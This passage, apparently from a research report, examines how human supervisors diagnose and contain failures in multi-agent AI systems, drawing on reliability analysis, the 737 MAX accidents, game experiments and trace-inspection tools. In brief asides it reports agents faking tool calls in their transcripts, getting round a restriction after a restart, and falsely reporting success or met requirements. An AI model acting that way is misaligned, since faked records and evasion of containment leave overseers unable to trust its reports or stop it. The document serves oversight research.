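The probability p(t) that the crew has not diagnosed the problem after t minutes starts at 1 and falls over time. To use it, the analyst works out how much time the crew has for diagnosis. Suppose a batch of quotes goes out at 5:00, the supervisor notices something odd at 4:30, and correcting the quotes takes 10 minutes once the cause is known. That leaves 20 minutes for diagnosis, so the chance of missing the deadline is p(20).

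Brysbaert's reading speeds give a rough curve of this kind for a simpler job, reading the shorter Magentic-One log once. At 20 minutes, the chance of not finishing is still close to 1, because even someone who reads 300 words a minute needs 21. By 36 minutes, when a reader at 175 words a minute finishes, it is close to 0. A plan that relies on someone reading that log from start to finish in 20 minutes will therefore nearly always fail. The curve doesn't apply directly to diagnosis, because a lucky supervisor could spot the cause on the first page.

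The averages from the annotation studies are not enough to estimate what share of diagnoses a supervisor could finish within a given time limit. Zhang and colleagues' experts took about 27 minutes per run on average. If every run took exactly 27 minutes, a supervisor with 20 minutes per run would never finish. If half the runs took 4 minutes and half took 50, the average would be the same, but the supervisor would finish half of them. To plan for deadlines, a team would need to record how long each diagnosis took, not only the total.

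People also change their pace when they have a deadline. In Swaroop and colleagues' second experiment, people without advice spent 86 seconds on a puzzle when they had no timer and 44 when they had one, but their score fell from 0.66 to 0.51. A curve drawn from the untimed group would have overstated how long people with a timer take to answer and left out their extra wrong answers. A confident wrong diagnosis at minute 10 can be worse for a supervisor than none, so it has to be counted as a failure for the curve to be useful.

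#### What newer methods changed

The older methods of human reliability analysis gave analysts definite numbers, but the NRC now acknowledges that many of these methods did not rest on strong data. Their results can therefore carry large uncertainties, sometimes large enough to affect the reliability of the NRC's decisions. There were also several methods to choose from, and in 2006 the Commission asked its advisory committee on reactor safeguards to work towards a single model, or at least guidance on which model to use when. *The General Methodology of An Integrated Human Event Analysis System (IDHEAS-G)* (Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra, 2021) presents the general method that the NRC's staff developed in response. *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)* (2022), by the same three authors, presents a version for assessing particular events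 and plant conditions.

A related version covers faults that begin inside a plant while it is producing power. According to the NRC, one aim was to reduce the differences between analysts' assessments of the same event. Analysts now start with a diagram of what the crew has to do, and the method models uncertainty about time.

The deadline can be as hard to predict as the diagnosis, and this uncertainty affects how often a supervisor runs out of time. In an invented example, a supervisor is equally likely to need 10, 15, 20 or 60 minutes. If the deadline is always 25 minutes away, the supervisor misses it 25% of the time. If the deadline is equally likely to be 5 or 45 minutes away, the average is still 25, but the supervisor always misses the short deadline and misses the long one 25% of the time, or 62.5% overall. A team that plans with averages would not notice the difference. Research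 on timing continues, for example in Idaho National Laboratory's *Use of Time Distributions to Predict Operator Procedure Performance* (2024).

The same reasoning applies to agents, but numbers from nuclear plants would not. Plant operators train together, follow written procedures and watch a plant whose possible faults engineers have catalogued for decades. A supervisor of agents may be working alone from a log on a kind of failure nobody has seen before. None of the studies of agent failures discussed so far gives a curve for people tracing those failures.

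### One faulty sensor and several alarms

A time limit harms diagnosis more when one fault sets off several alarms. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined such a case in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), after two Boeing 737 MAX crashes within five months killed 346 people. The aircraft had a system called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor showed it pointing too high relative to the airflow. On both flights, one of the two sensors gave a false high reading, and MCAS kept pushing the nose down.

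The same false reading also set off the captain's stall warning, which shakes the control column, and alerts that the two sides' airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. Boeing had tested pilots' responses to a mistaken MCAS activation in a simulator, and had assumed that they would recognise the problem and act immediately. But the tests reproduced only the movement of the tail surface that tilts the nose, without the other alarms that a bad sensor would set off. The pilots in the accidents did not respond as Boeing had assumed. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered the effect of several simultaneous alerts, and recommended systems that show pilots more clearly which action to take first. It based its findings on the preliminary accident reports, and it does not blame the alerts alone.

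A multi-agent system can produce a similar set of symptoms. If an old price list reaches ten quotes, a supervisor may get complaints about totals, a warning about profit margins and a failed consistency check, and start three separate investigations. This parallel is an inference, since nobody in the case was supervising AI agents. It suggests that a team testing how quickly its supervisors react should plant the original fault and let every resulting alarm go off, rather than show them a single symptom.

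### Containing first and tracing later

On the flight before the first crash, a different crew had the same problem in the same aircraft. After several unwanted nose-down movements, the captain switched off the electric motor that MCAS worked through. When he switched it back on, the problem returned almost at once, so he switched it off again. The crew adjusted the tail by hand for the rest of the flight and landed safely. Afterwards, the captain reported a set of alerts and a warning light to the engineer. The sensors still disagreed by about 20 degrees on the next flight, which crashed.

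That crew contained the failure without tracing it to the sensor. Containing the failure first also makes sense for agents whenever waiting is expensive. Suppose the quoting system sends a quote every five minutes, each one €220 too low. A supervisor who reads the log for half an hour before acting lets six more quotes go out and could lose €1,320. If the supervisor holds the emails before reading the log, six customers wait up to half an hour for their quotes.

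#### What to decide at once

Whether to stop depends on three quantities: the probability p that the system is doing harm, the harm H that stopping would prevent, and the cost C of stopping. It is worth stopping when

p × H > C

Knowing the cause can change the supervisor's estimate of p or H, but the cause itself isn't in this formula. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders knew much of the cause but underestimated H.

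The supervisor first has to decide which actions can't be undone, such as sending an email, paying out money or deleting a file. A person must approve those actions until the supervisor knows more. The next decision is how much else to stop.

| Measure | What it prevents | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Hold outgoing emails | New wrong quotes reaching customers | Quotes already sent, and agents that go on producing wrong ones |
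| Stop the calculating agent | New totals with rounded prices | The old price list, and orders waiting for a total |
| Stop all agents | Any new action | Half-finished orders and waiting customers |
| Restart the system | Further work on whatever was stuck | Both faults, with less evidence of them |

When supervisors know so little, the best measure is usually the narrowest one that blocks the harm, because it doesn't depend on guessing correctly which agent is at fault. Here that means holding the emails. Stopping the calculating agent would assume that it caused the failure, which is only half right. The narrow measure fails if the agents can get round it, as OpenAI's agents did after the July restart, so stopping everything is safer when agents look for ways round a restriction.

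The supervisor also has to find out which errors have already got through, because holding the next email does not help a customer who received a wrong quote an hour ago.

#### What to save before a restart

A restart can clear an agent's memory, temporary files and pending messages, all of which a supervisor may need to trace the cause of a failure. The list below is based on what investigators and researchers in earlier cases lacked or had to reconstruct, not on a tested procedure.

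- The full trace, with a time for every action. METR's investigators lacked these times.
- The tools' own records. Some of OpenAI's agents had faked tool calls in their transcripts, and a separate record would show which calls really took place.
- The files and data as the agents saw them. If someone replaces the old price list during the repair, the research agent will look as if it read the right one.
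- The exact model, instructions and settings, and the state of the surrounding software, including the position of any random-number generator. Pakhomov and Nijkamp's restored runs diverged because that position was missing.
- Messages between agents, including those still waiting for delivery. OpenAI's repairs in early July included wiping the agents' messages, and a team that does the same should copy them first.

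A supervisor cannot collect all this by hand during an incident, so the system has to record most of it continuously. The supervisor can then save the evidence with one command and no longer has to choose between saving it and containing the failure. If there is no time to copy anything, preventing serious harm comes first.

#### When stopping does harm

Stopping a process doesn't undo what it has already done. In the second 737 MAX crash, the crew apparently switched off the motor that MCAS used to push the nose down, but by then the aircraft was set to fly nose-down, and they had to keep pulling on the controls to hold it level. Recorder data suggest that the motor was on again about half a minute before impact, and MCAS pushed the nose down once more. Likewise, if a supervisor halts an agent system after one agent has cancelled a customer's old order but before another has placed the new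 one, the customer has no order. A team therefore needs to work out in advance where a run can stop safely and who will finish the work by hand.

Stopping an agent also does harm when people depend on the service and the error is small. If a hospital switches off its appointment-scheduling agent because the agent has misspelt some names, that will probably cause more trouble than the misspellings did. In the formula, C is large and H is small. If the supervisor guesses wrong and switches off an agent that was catching other agents' errors, H can go up.

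Most agent systems are easier to pause than an aircraft in flight, so containing a failure before diagnosing it is more attractive for them than the 737 MAX case suggests. But the pause has to last until someone finds the cause or a way to work safely without knowing it. After the first crash, the US aviation regulator told pilots who had this fault to leave the motor off for the rest of the flight.

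## Several AI advisers and an outcome that comes late

A supervisor who has stopped the incorrect quotes but has no time to read the log may change one agent's instructions and see whether the next quote is right. However, that quote also depends on several agents and many steps, so if it is wrong too, the supervisor may not know what to change next.

Parakh and Feigh (2026), in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, studied people playing a computer game that resembles the supervisor's problem quite closely. They conclude that players often corrected the wrong thing after losing, but the published statistics support this conclusion less well than they first appear to.

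### The naval game

Each player commanded five aircraft and had to defend one aircraft carrier while attacking another. A game lasted seven minutes, or less if either carrier was destroyed. Two AI advisers sent chat messages once a minute. The defence AI suggested how many aircraft to send to the player's own carrier, and the offence AI suggested how many to send against the enemy's. The player then had 30 seconds to type in an allocation while the game went on. The software controlled the flying and shooting.

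Each aircraft could launch only once and stay active for at most two minutes. The player had five aircraft, and so at most ten aircraft-minutes to cover two regions for seven minutes. A player who launched all five at the start had none left for later attacks.

Parakh and Feigh trained both advisers by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error. Each adviser received information only about its own region, and neither gave the best possible advice. The defence AI tended to send several aircraft as soon as the enemy appeared, but the highest scores were associated with sending them late and a few at a time, so a good player had to overrule it.

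The score was the damage to the enemy carrier minus the damage to the player's own. Players got some feedback before the end because both sides' running scores stayed on the screen. But an aircraft launched in minute 2 could affect the score for several minutes, while the player's other actions were affecting it too. The final score box showed every negative result as 0, so it didn't show players how much they had lost by or whether they had lost by less than before.

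The analysis covers 26 of the 30 participants. Of the other four, three had played a version in which all six games were identical, and one had used the interface incorrectly. The 26 were all video game players aged 18 to 39. Each played two practice games and then six that counted, which gives 156 games and 130 pairs of consecutive games.

Half of the players saw a confidence score next to each suggestion. Sixteen played the games in the order medium, easy, hard, medium, easy, hard, and the other ten played the first hard game before the first easy one. The advisers were well trained in the medium and hard games and poorly trained in the easy ones. Scores were highest in the games with the worst advice, which could mislead a player who judged the advisers by results.

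For the analysis, Parakh and Feigh pooled all the players and reduced each game to a strategy label:

| Position on the scale | What the player did |
|---|---|
| 0 | Put most aircraft into attack |
| 1 | Balanced the two, and sent defenders late and gradually |
| 2 | Balanced the two, and sent defenders either late but together or at once but gradually |
| 3 | Balanced the two, and sent defenders at once and together |
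| 4 | Kept most aircraft for defence |
| Off the scale | Balanced the two, but sent defenders when no enemy was there |

The scale runs from bold to cautious. Balanced games also got a second label for whether the player attacked early or late, with early attacks counted as bold.

### What players changed after losing

Parakh and Feigh compared each game with the same player's next one. They first tested whether people changed strategy more after a bad game (a final score of 0) than after a good one (a score of at least 1), and report that this depended on the strategy. Players at positions 0 and 3 often moved to another position after a bad game and moved less often after a good one. Players at position 4 mostly stayed after a bad game. The difference between strategies had a p-value of 0.008, so a pattern this strong would appear less than 1% of the time if outcomes had no such effect.

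Parakh and Feigh then measured the direction of each change by subtracting the old position from the new one. Players became more cautious after losing by at least four points than after winning by at least four (U = 547, p = 0.043). The difference was not reliable when the analysis also included smaller wins and losses, down to one point (p = 0.135).

The third result is the most important for their argument. Among balanced players who kept the same defensive strategy, many switched from an early to a late attack after a bad game, but after a good game they tended to keep their timing (p = 0.002). A wider analysis that included players who had moved between the balanced strategies gave p = 0.005. But the timing of the defence affected the score more than that of the attack, so Parakh and Feigh conclude that players blamed the wrong part of their play, which they call biased error attribution.

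#### What the tests seem to have counted

The test behind p = 0.002 may not have measured switching at all. Parakh and Feigh used a Poisson regression, a model for counts, and in a model as simple as theirs the published numbers are enough to work out the counts behind them. For early attacks in bad games, the coefficient is 1.7047 and its standard error is 0.302. The average count is then e^1.7047 = 5.5 and the total is 1/0.302², or about 11. A total of 11 with an average of 5.5 means two cells, presumably one for players who kept their timing and one for players who changed it. The same calculation for the other groups gives this table:

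| Timing of the attack | Bad games | Good games |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 11 | 4 |
| Late | 2 | 10 |

These counts are reconstructed, but they reproduce the published test statistic of 9.18. If they are right, the model pooled the players who changed their timing with those who kept it. In that case, it compares how often early and late attacks came with bad scores, and cannot show who switched afterwards.

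The first result has the same problem. Its coefficients imply 122 pairs of games, out of a possible 130. If the model had included only pairs in which the player changed strategy, nearly every player would have changed after nearly every game, but Parakh and Feigh write that many did not.

The counts also weaken the claim that players corrected the wrong thing. Early attacks ended badly in 11 of 15 games and late ones in 2 of 12. In the wider analysis, the figures are 16 of 24 and 6 of 23. A player who attacked early, lost, and attacked later in the next game may have learned something useful. But players may instead have attacked early mainly in hard games, which they would have lost anyway, and the table doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

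The shift towards caution after heavy losses may have a simpler cause. A player at position 0 can only move towards caution, and a player at position 4 can only move away from it. By the same reconstruction, 20 of 28 games at position 0 ended badly, but only 4 of 12 at position 4. So even if everyone had picked their next strategy at random, players would have seemed to become more cautious after losing than after winning. The reconstruction doesn't cover heavy losses separately, so it's unclear how much of the shift this explains.

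Players may still have switched. Parakh and Feigh also charted changes from game to game and describe shifts from early to late attack after bad games as frequent. But at most 11 pairs of games in the main analysis could have contained such a shift.

### One score and many decisions

Parakh and Feigh attribute their results to credit assignment, which means working out how much each earlier decision contributed to a later outcome. In *Credit Assignment*, Nguyen, McDonald and Gonzalez (2023) use chess as the standard example, since a player learns only at the end whether the game is won and then has to judge every move.

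The naval game is harder than this in one respect, because 14 numbers, entered two at a time, lead to a single final score. The numbers are also linked, since an aircraft that attacks in minute 2 is not available for defence in minute 5. If the defence then fails, the cause could be the number of defenders in minute 5 or the attack three minutes earlier. The player also has to work out whether the defence AI's request was too low, the offence AI's request was too high, or both were reasonable but incompatible. Each AI had information only about its own region, so neither could warn the player about a conflict with the other.

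A supervisor of the quoting system has a similar problem, because a wrong total is only one piece of information about nine steps. Nguyen and colleagues describe rules that a learner could use to assign credit for such a result to the steps that led to it. Let R be the final result, T the last step and x the credit given to an earlier step l.

- Equal credit gives every step the whole result: x = R.
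- Discounted credit gives earlier steps less: x = γ^(T−l) × R, where γ is a number between 0 and 1.
- Temporal-difference learning compares the value the learner expected at each step with the value it expects at the next, and adjusts the first towards the second. Over many attempts, news of the final result works its way back to the early steps.

Equal credit assigns the full €220 loss at step 9 to each of three steps, namely the old price list at step 3, the rounding at step 6 and the email. Discounted credit with γ = 0.8 assigns €220 to the email, €113 to the rounding and €58 to the price list, so the email gets the most blame even though it only copied the total. Neither rule can find the fault from a single run, because neither uses any information about what the steps did. A learner would need many runs in which different steps went wrong.

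#### How people handle a late result

Nguyen and colleagues gave people this kind of repetition in two online experiments. Players moved through an 11-by-11 grid to find the most valuable of four targets. Every move carried a small penalty, and players learned a target's value only when they reached it. Each player had 40 attempts at the same grid. In simple grids, the best target was one step further away than the nearest alternative, and in complex grids it was four steps further. In the first experiment, players saw the whole grid, but each cell's contents were hidden until they moved there. In the second, they saw only their current cell.

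| Who played | Found the best target, simple grids | Found the best target, complex grids |
|---|---|---|
| People who saw the grid | 71% | 48% |
| People who saw only their current cell | 63% | 24% |
| Model with equal credit | 80% | 73% |
| Same model with temporal-difference learning | 68% | 62% |

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that equal credit matches people best. The averages in the table don't support this, because the temporal-difference model is closer to people in all four comparisons. Their case rests more on how performance changed over the 40 attempts. People and the equal-credit model did fairly well from the start, while the temporal-difference models began very badly and improved steeply. This is some evidence about how people begin, but it doesn't establish that they blame every step equally. In the simple grids, people who saw the layout also took the shortest route to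 the best target 66% of the time, compared with 14% for the equal-credit model, so they evidently knew more about individual moves than they would have learned from equal credit.

The more useful result for supervisors is that, in complex grids, people who could see the layout found the best target twice as often as those who could not. The two groups came from separate experiments, with about 100 people in each group, but the grids and rewards were the same. The difference suggests that a picture of how the parts of a task fit together helps people learn from a late result. In the quoting system, this could be a diagram showing which agents use each agent's output.

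Both experiments used the same delay, so they don't show how much harm it did. Their players had 40 attempts at an unchanging problem, while the naval players had six attempts across three levels of difficulty. A supervisor will often have one failed run and a system that somebody has changed since the last run.

### What the naval experiment can't separate

The naval game in Parakh and Feigh's study always had a time limit, a late score and two advisers. If players did correct the wrong thing, we can't tell which of the three, if any, was responsible. To find out, researchers would have to vary them separately, for example by letting some players pause the game and giving others a single adviser for both regions.

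The order of the games may also explain some changes of strategy. For the 16 players who had their first easy game before their first hard one, a hard game followed every easy one. Players could see the enemy aircraft and the aircraft's health, so someone who won an easy game and then changed strategy may have been responding to the stronger enemy. The models that Parakh and Feigh describe include the previous strategy and outcome but not the difficulty of either game.

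The claim that attributions were wrong also requires a correct answer to compare them with. Parakh and Feigh inferred the best strategy from the scores in their participants' games, and say they have no proof it was optimal. The reconstructed counts include only three games with late and gradual defence, all with good scores. The total may be higher because the counts leave out each player's last game, but this is weak evidence on which to base a standard for everyone else.

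They also judged players against a reference sequence of suggestions, recorded when the AI advisers played without a person. They counted an attribution error whenever a player did not follow or overrule the AI as the sequence required. But once a player makes a different decision, the game changes and the advisers make different suggestions, so some players were judged partly on suggestions they never received. Pakhomov and Nijkamp's objection to inferring causes from a trace also applies here. To show that a particular launch lost the game, someone would have to return to that moment, change the launch and play on.

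A player who changed the wrong decision may still have blamed the right adviser. Parakh and Feigh suggest that players may have attributed their losses to weak defence and held back the attack to keep aircraft in reserve. Both regions drew on the same five aircraft, so this could strengthen the defence. Such a player would have located the problem correctly, though the remedy may have been poor.

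The players' own explanations could have helped here. After every game, Parakh and Feigh asked players how far they trusted each adviser, whether either had made a completely wrong suggestion, and what they would do differently next time, but did not analyse the answers. Until someone does, the claim that players misattributed responsibility between the advisers remains an interpretation of how they moved their aircraft.

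### Corrections that haven't taken effect yet

A much older experiment, which involved no AI, provides better evidence that delays mislead people. Sterman (1987), in *Modeling Managerial Behavior*, published in a journal in 1989, analysed a board game about distributing beer. Four people play a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each orders beer from the next one up the chain and waits several weeks of game time for it to arrive. A case in stock costs $0.50 a week and an unfilled order for a case costs $1.

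Customers buy four cases a week for the first four weeks, then eight a week until the end. That is the only outside disturbance, but the players' stocks swung from severe shortage to large surplus. At their peak, the factory's production orders averaged 32 cases a week. Teams' costs were on average ten times those of a simple ordering rule that had well-chosen settings and used no more information than the players had. Sterman drew these figures from 11 games with 44 players, after discarding 37 other games because of bookkeeping errors. The players he kept were probably more careful than average, so he is unlikely to have exaggerated how badly people do.

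The main error was to forget beer that was already on its way. Sterman fitted the players' orders to a rule of roughly this form:

order = expected demand + α × (target − stock − β × beer on its way)

Here α is how strongly the player reacts to a shortage, and β is the share of the beer on its way that the player takes into account. β averaged only 0.34, while the best value was 1. Suppose the target is 12 cases, the player has 4, another 8 are coming, and α is 1. A player who counts all 8 incoming cases orders nothing beyond expected demand. With β = 0.34, the player orders about 5 extra cases, then orders more the next week because stock is still below the target. Sterman compares this with a diner who orders another dinner every time the waiter passes, until the first one arrives.

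Most players also blamed outside events for the swings, although their own orders had caused them. Sterman suspects that this keeps people from learning, since someone who thinks the customers are erratic has no reason to change their own orders.

The same mistake is easy to make when repairing an agent system. Suppose the supervisor replaces the old price list at 2:00, while ten quotes based on the old prices are waiting to go out. At 2:10 a customer complains about another wrong total. If the supervisor has forgotten the ten quotes, the correction will seem to have failed, and they may undo it or change a second agent. This is an inference from the beer game, which involved ordering stock rather than diagnosis, but the remedy takes little effort. If the system records when each run began and which files it used, the supervisor can judge a correction using only the runs that started after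 it.

### Blaming one party

Just as the beer players blamed something outside their control, people who share a decision with an AI may blame the AI. In *Responsibility Attribution in Human Interactions with Everyday AI Systems*, Brailsford, Vetere and Velloso (2025) asked 321 people to assign responsibility for the results of decisions that a person and an AI had made together. They varied whether the result was good or bad, and whether participants judged it as the person involved or as an observer. Overall, participants tended to hold the AI more responsible.

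Parakh and Feigh also cite this study's finding that people tended to share responsibility between the person and the AI after good outcomes but to place it on one party, not consistently the person or the AI, after bad ones. They believe that players of the naval game tended to blame a loss on one of the two advisers. But they inferred this from how people played, whereas Brailsford and colleagues asked people about responsibility directly. Judging who is responsible also differs from finding faults, because a supervisor can reasonably hold one agent most responsible and still need to repair two.

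Habitually looking for a single cause would do the most harm when a failure has more than one. In the wrong quote, correcting only the price list or only the rounding brings the total closer to the right figure but leaves it wrong, and the supervisor can mistake the improvement for confirmation that they found the cause.

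## Dividing a run into levels and steps

A supervisor who has 15 minutes for a log that takes 30 to read needs a way to skip most of it. A decomposition aid splits a run, its outcome or the work of diagnosis into parts a person can judge one at a time. The simplest aids split the run itself, either by grouping its steps under headings, like a table of contents, or by letting the supervisor examine one step at a time.

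### From a log to three levels

Sheng, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe an aid of this kind, DiLLS, for multi-agent systems with an orchestrator. They first interviewed eight people who build such systems. All eight found it hard to get an overview from a log, and some reconstructed the agents' plan by hand in their notes. DiLLS does this work for them at three levels taken from a psychological theory of human activity: activities, actions and operations. For example, if the activity is a volunteer event, the actions include finding volunteers, and the operations include sending each email.

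Applied to agents, the activity is the whole attempt to answer a request. DiLLS builds and shows the levels as follows:

1. While the system runs, added prompts ask the agents for information that the log might otherwise lack, such as why they changed a plan and whether the last operation made progress.
2. An AI model summarises each operation and its result.
3. The top view lists each plan and its actions. Every action has a status (completed, failed or not started), the names of the agents involved, and a row of markers for progress or no progress. A warning icon shows where the system gave up on one plan and made another.
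4. Clicking on a stretch of markers opens the list of operations behind it.
5. Clicking on an operation opens the original log entry.

Dividing a run into levels can save a lot of reading. Suppose a run of 90 operations consists of three plans, with five actions per plan and six operations per action. A supervisor who reads the three plans, the five actions of the failed plan and the six operations of the failed action reads 14 short entries instead of 90 long ones.

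The saving depends on the statuses pointing to the fault. In the example of the wrong quote, they probably wouldn't:

| Action | Likely status | What actually happened |
|---|---|---|
| Find the unit price | Completed | The research agent opened an old price list |
| Calculate the total | Completed | The calculating agent rounded €12.40 down to €12 |
| Send the quote | Completed | The writing agent correctly copied a wrong total |

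An agent that doesn't detect its own mistake will report that it has finished, and a supervisor who opens only the failed actions would miss the mistake. About three quarters of the failures in *MAESTRO* were silent in this way, so the problem is unlikely to be rare.

Progress markers can be wrong too. In Sheng and colleagues' study, the system counted it as progress when the agents revised their plan, found the same article as before, and again failed to get the information they needed from it. One participant noticed the mistake by reading the details under the marker. A failed action may be harmless, since a later action can make up for it, as one of the interviewed developers pointed out.

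### What twelve developers reported

Sheng and colleagues tested DiLLS with 12 developers, who each diagnosed two failed runs of Magentic-One. They used DiLLS for one run and a chronological log for the other, with 20 minutes per run. The study used four runs, and three developers reviewed each run in each condition.

| Measure | Chronological log | DiLLS |
|---|---|---|
| Failures reported per person | 2.25 | 3.67 |
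| Share of failures found by all three reviewers | 20% | 58% |
| Share found by only one reviewer | 50% | 17% |
| Confidence (out of 5) | 3.42 | 4.50 |

The differences in reported failures and confidence are statistically significant. DiLLS helped most with two kinds of failure: plans that could not have worked and planned actions that the agents skipped. This makes sense, because in a chronological log the plan and its execution can be many pages apart, and one participant said comparing them took constant scrolling.

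Sheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no verified answers to compare the reports with, so none of these measures shows how accurate the reports were. They asked participants for evidence of each failure and a proposed remedy, but nobody tried the remedies. Some of the additional failures may have been harmless or wrongly identified. Even if they were all real, a supervisor looking for the decisive error would have more candidates to sort through.

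The agreement figures are also less impressive than they look. Sheng and colleagues describe them as agreement on types of failure, and the numbers fit that description. The twelve reviewers averaged 3.67 findings each, or 44 in total, and no way of dividing 44 findings among them gives the published percentages. Twelve types of failure across the four runs, split into 2, 3 and 7, would give exactly those percentages. If they counted this way, two people who both reported a failed operation would count as agreeing even if they meant different operations.

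The reviewers' agreement is weak evidence that they are right, because they all read the same summary. If DiLLS wrongly marks an action as failed, all three may report that error. Three people who read the raw log are more likely to make different mistakes, and their disagreement would show that someone is wrong. Confidence is also weak evidence, because a tidy list of statuses can make people feel that they have covered everything, whether or not the statuses are right.

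DiLLS may still have improved accuracy, plausibly because users could see the plan next to its execution. Finding out would require repeating the study with runs whose cause of failure is already known.

### Aids tested on known faults

Debuggers let programmers pause a program at a chosen point and continue one instruction at a time. *AgentStepper* (Hutter and Pradel, 2026) adapts this idea to coding agents. It can pause an agent before and after each request to the language model and each tool call, and the user can edit a message before the agent continues.

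AgentStepper shows a run as two chats side by side, one between the agent's software and the model and one between the software and its tools. Another AI model summarizes each message in a sentence, and one click opens the full text. After every tool call, AgentStepper saves the code the agent is working on and shows which lines have changed.

Hutter and Pradel split 12 computer science students and doctoral candidates into two groups. One used AgentStepper and the other read the raw logs in an ordinary code editor.

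| Task | Time limit | Raw logs | AgentStepper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer 14 questions about what an agent did | 25 minutes | 64% (median score) | 67% |
| Find the bug in a program-repair agent | 12 minutes | 1 of 6 people | 3 of 5 |
| Find the bug in an agent that sets up software | 12 minutes | 1 of 6 people | 3 of 5 |

The AgentStepper group had only five people for the bug-finding task because Hutter and Pradel excluded someone who already knew the two agents. Over both bugs, the success rate was 17% with raw logs and 60% with AgentStepper. Because the researchers knew what the bugs were, these results are more direct evidence about finding causes than those of the DiLLS study.

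This evidence is still weak. Hutter and Pradel report a statistically significant difference for each bug, but the numbers seem too small to support that. Four of the eleven participants found each bug. If the aid had made no difference, three or more of those four would have been in the AgentStepper group about 20% of the time by chance. The participants also worked from recorded runs, so the study tested the display but not the ability to pause a live agent.

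The repair agent's bug suggests that the display helped by comparing saved copies of the code. A fault in the agent's software kept its changes from reaching the code, yet the tool reported success. The saved copies showed that nothing had changed. Hutter and Pradel think that the comparison and the one-sentence summaries both helped, but only the comparison could expose a false success message. For the wrong quote, an equivalent display would put the price list's date next to the research agent's statement that it had found the price.

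*From Watching to Steering* (Yan, Lei and colleagues, 2026) reports the most favourable result for a restructured trace. Its tool, VibeTrace, draws a coding agent's run as a branching diagram, grouped by subtask, with failed steps in red. Twenty people answered ten multiple-choice questions, half of them using the diagram and half using the coding agent's normal text output. They got 95% right with the diagram, in an average of 44 seconds per question, compared with 76% in 100 seconds with the text.

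Here the questions had correct answers, and people became faster and more accurate. But the averages combine questions about the cause of a failure with questions about where an error was or what the agent had done. Each question also covered only part of a session and came with a short list of possible answers. A supervisor has to think of the possible answers first, which may be the hardest part.

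Marking errors in red doesn't show which are causes and which are symptoms, as one of Yan and colleagues' users found. His agent had researched two designs but failed to produce the web page he wanted, and the diagram showed three errors. One was a temporary limit on web searches, which did no harm because later searches worked. The other two occurred because the agent had no tool for writing files. It tried to pass a whole document through a single command, then called a writing tool that it didn't have. The user got this explanation from the agent's closing summary, which happened to be right.

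*TraceView* (Sajadi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) draws a repair agent's thoughts, actions and results as a graph. In a survey, five researchers generally found it more efficient than raw logs, although at least one gave the lowest possible rating for being able to interpret the graph without guessing. The survey measured only opinions, not whether anyone diagnosed a failure correctly.

### When the summary hides the fault

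Supervisors may well read only the summary. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites interviews with 17 developers who mostly oversaw agents through spot checks and rules of thumb rather than full review. If the summary omits the faulty detail, someone who reads only the summary has little reason to look for it.

A true summary of a run can easily leave out a guess the agent made. For *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) asked 12 people to use a web-browsing agent to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. In six cases, the agent could not find the child's price and estimated it. Only three of the six people noticed. "Compared annual passes with daily tickets" would be a true summary of such a run, but it would not tell the reader that the price was an estimate.

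In their next study, 12 people saw finished tasks with one of three kinds of summary and judged whether the agent's answer was correct. These are the results for wrong answers:

| Summary | Correctly judged | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Flowchart of the agent's actions | 39% | 427 seconds |
| Short text with links to the evidence | 52% | 294 seconds |
| Checklist of requirements and list of assumptions | 65% | 542 seconds |

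Each kind of summary came with different tasks, so the tasks may explain some of the difference. The participants' explanations are better evidence. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often said the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart encourages this, because a sensible series of steps looks the same whether or not the agent did each one properly. The list of assumptions instead draws attention to choices the agent made without asking, such as using an estimated price.

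But a checklist can be wrong too. The researchers wrote the summaries by hand and deliberately followed the agent's account, so if the agent falsely claimed to have met a requirement, the checklist showed that requirement as met. An AI model that summarises a log without checking it against anything else will often repeat false claims in the same way.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then linked the checklist to the full trace and tested this new interface with 12 new people. Each person judged four answers with the new interface and four with the ordinary trace, and half of the answers were wrong. A timer turned red after five minutes. Accuracy was 77% with the new interface and 73% with the ordinary trace.

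This small difference comes entirely from two correct answers that people rejected when they used the ordinary trace. The published averages imply that they caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either interface. With the new interface, they took 230 seconds instead of 271 when they caught an error, but they were also more confident in the wrong answers they accepted (4.82 out of 7, compared with 3.64).

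Other tests of accuracy have found little or no improvement. *HANSEL* (2026), a tool that picks out evidence for a web agent's answer, raised accuracy on wrong answers from 60.7% to 67.9%, but its overall improvement was not statistically significant. *ReTrace* (2025) reorganised AI models' reasoning into diagrams and found no gain, but its questions were so easy that people who read the raw text got 17 of 18 right.

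In these studies, people judged whether an answer was right, whereas a supervisor tracing a failure already knows it was wrong. That knowledge should make the supervisor more suspicious of a process that looks reasonable. But if every step looks reasonable, the summary doesn't help them decide which steps to open. It is safer to use a summary to find the steps where a mistake would have changed the result, and then open the original evidence for those steps, even if their status is "completed". In the quote run, that means opening the price list and redoing the multiplication.

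### Search by halves

A supervisor can also divide a run without special software. Suppose a run of 90 steps contains one error, and the work is wrong from that step onwards. The supervisor checks the work after step 45. If it is still sound, the error is in steps 46 to 90. If not, the error is in steps 1 to 45. The next check divides the remaining steps in the same way. At most 45 steps remain after one check, then 23, 12, 6, 3, 2 and 1, so seven checks are enough, whereas checking each step from the start could take 90. In general, a run of n steps needs log₂ n checks, rounded up.

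A supervisor who makes seven checks in 15 minutes has about two minutes for each, and an average reader can read roughly 510 words in that time. That may be enough to judge a price or a total, but not to work out what 45 steps have achieved.

The method is also sensitive to mistakes. One wrong check sends the supervisor into the half without the error, and nothing in the basic procedure leads back. If each check is right 90% of the time, and mistakes are independent, the chance that all seven are right is

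0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48

so the search ends at the wrong step slightly more often than at the right one. To succeed 95% of the time, the supervisor would need checks that are right 99.3% of the time.

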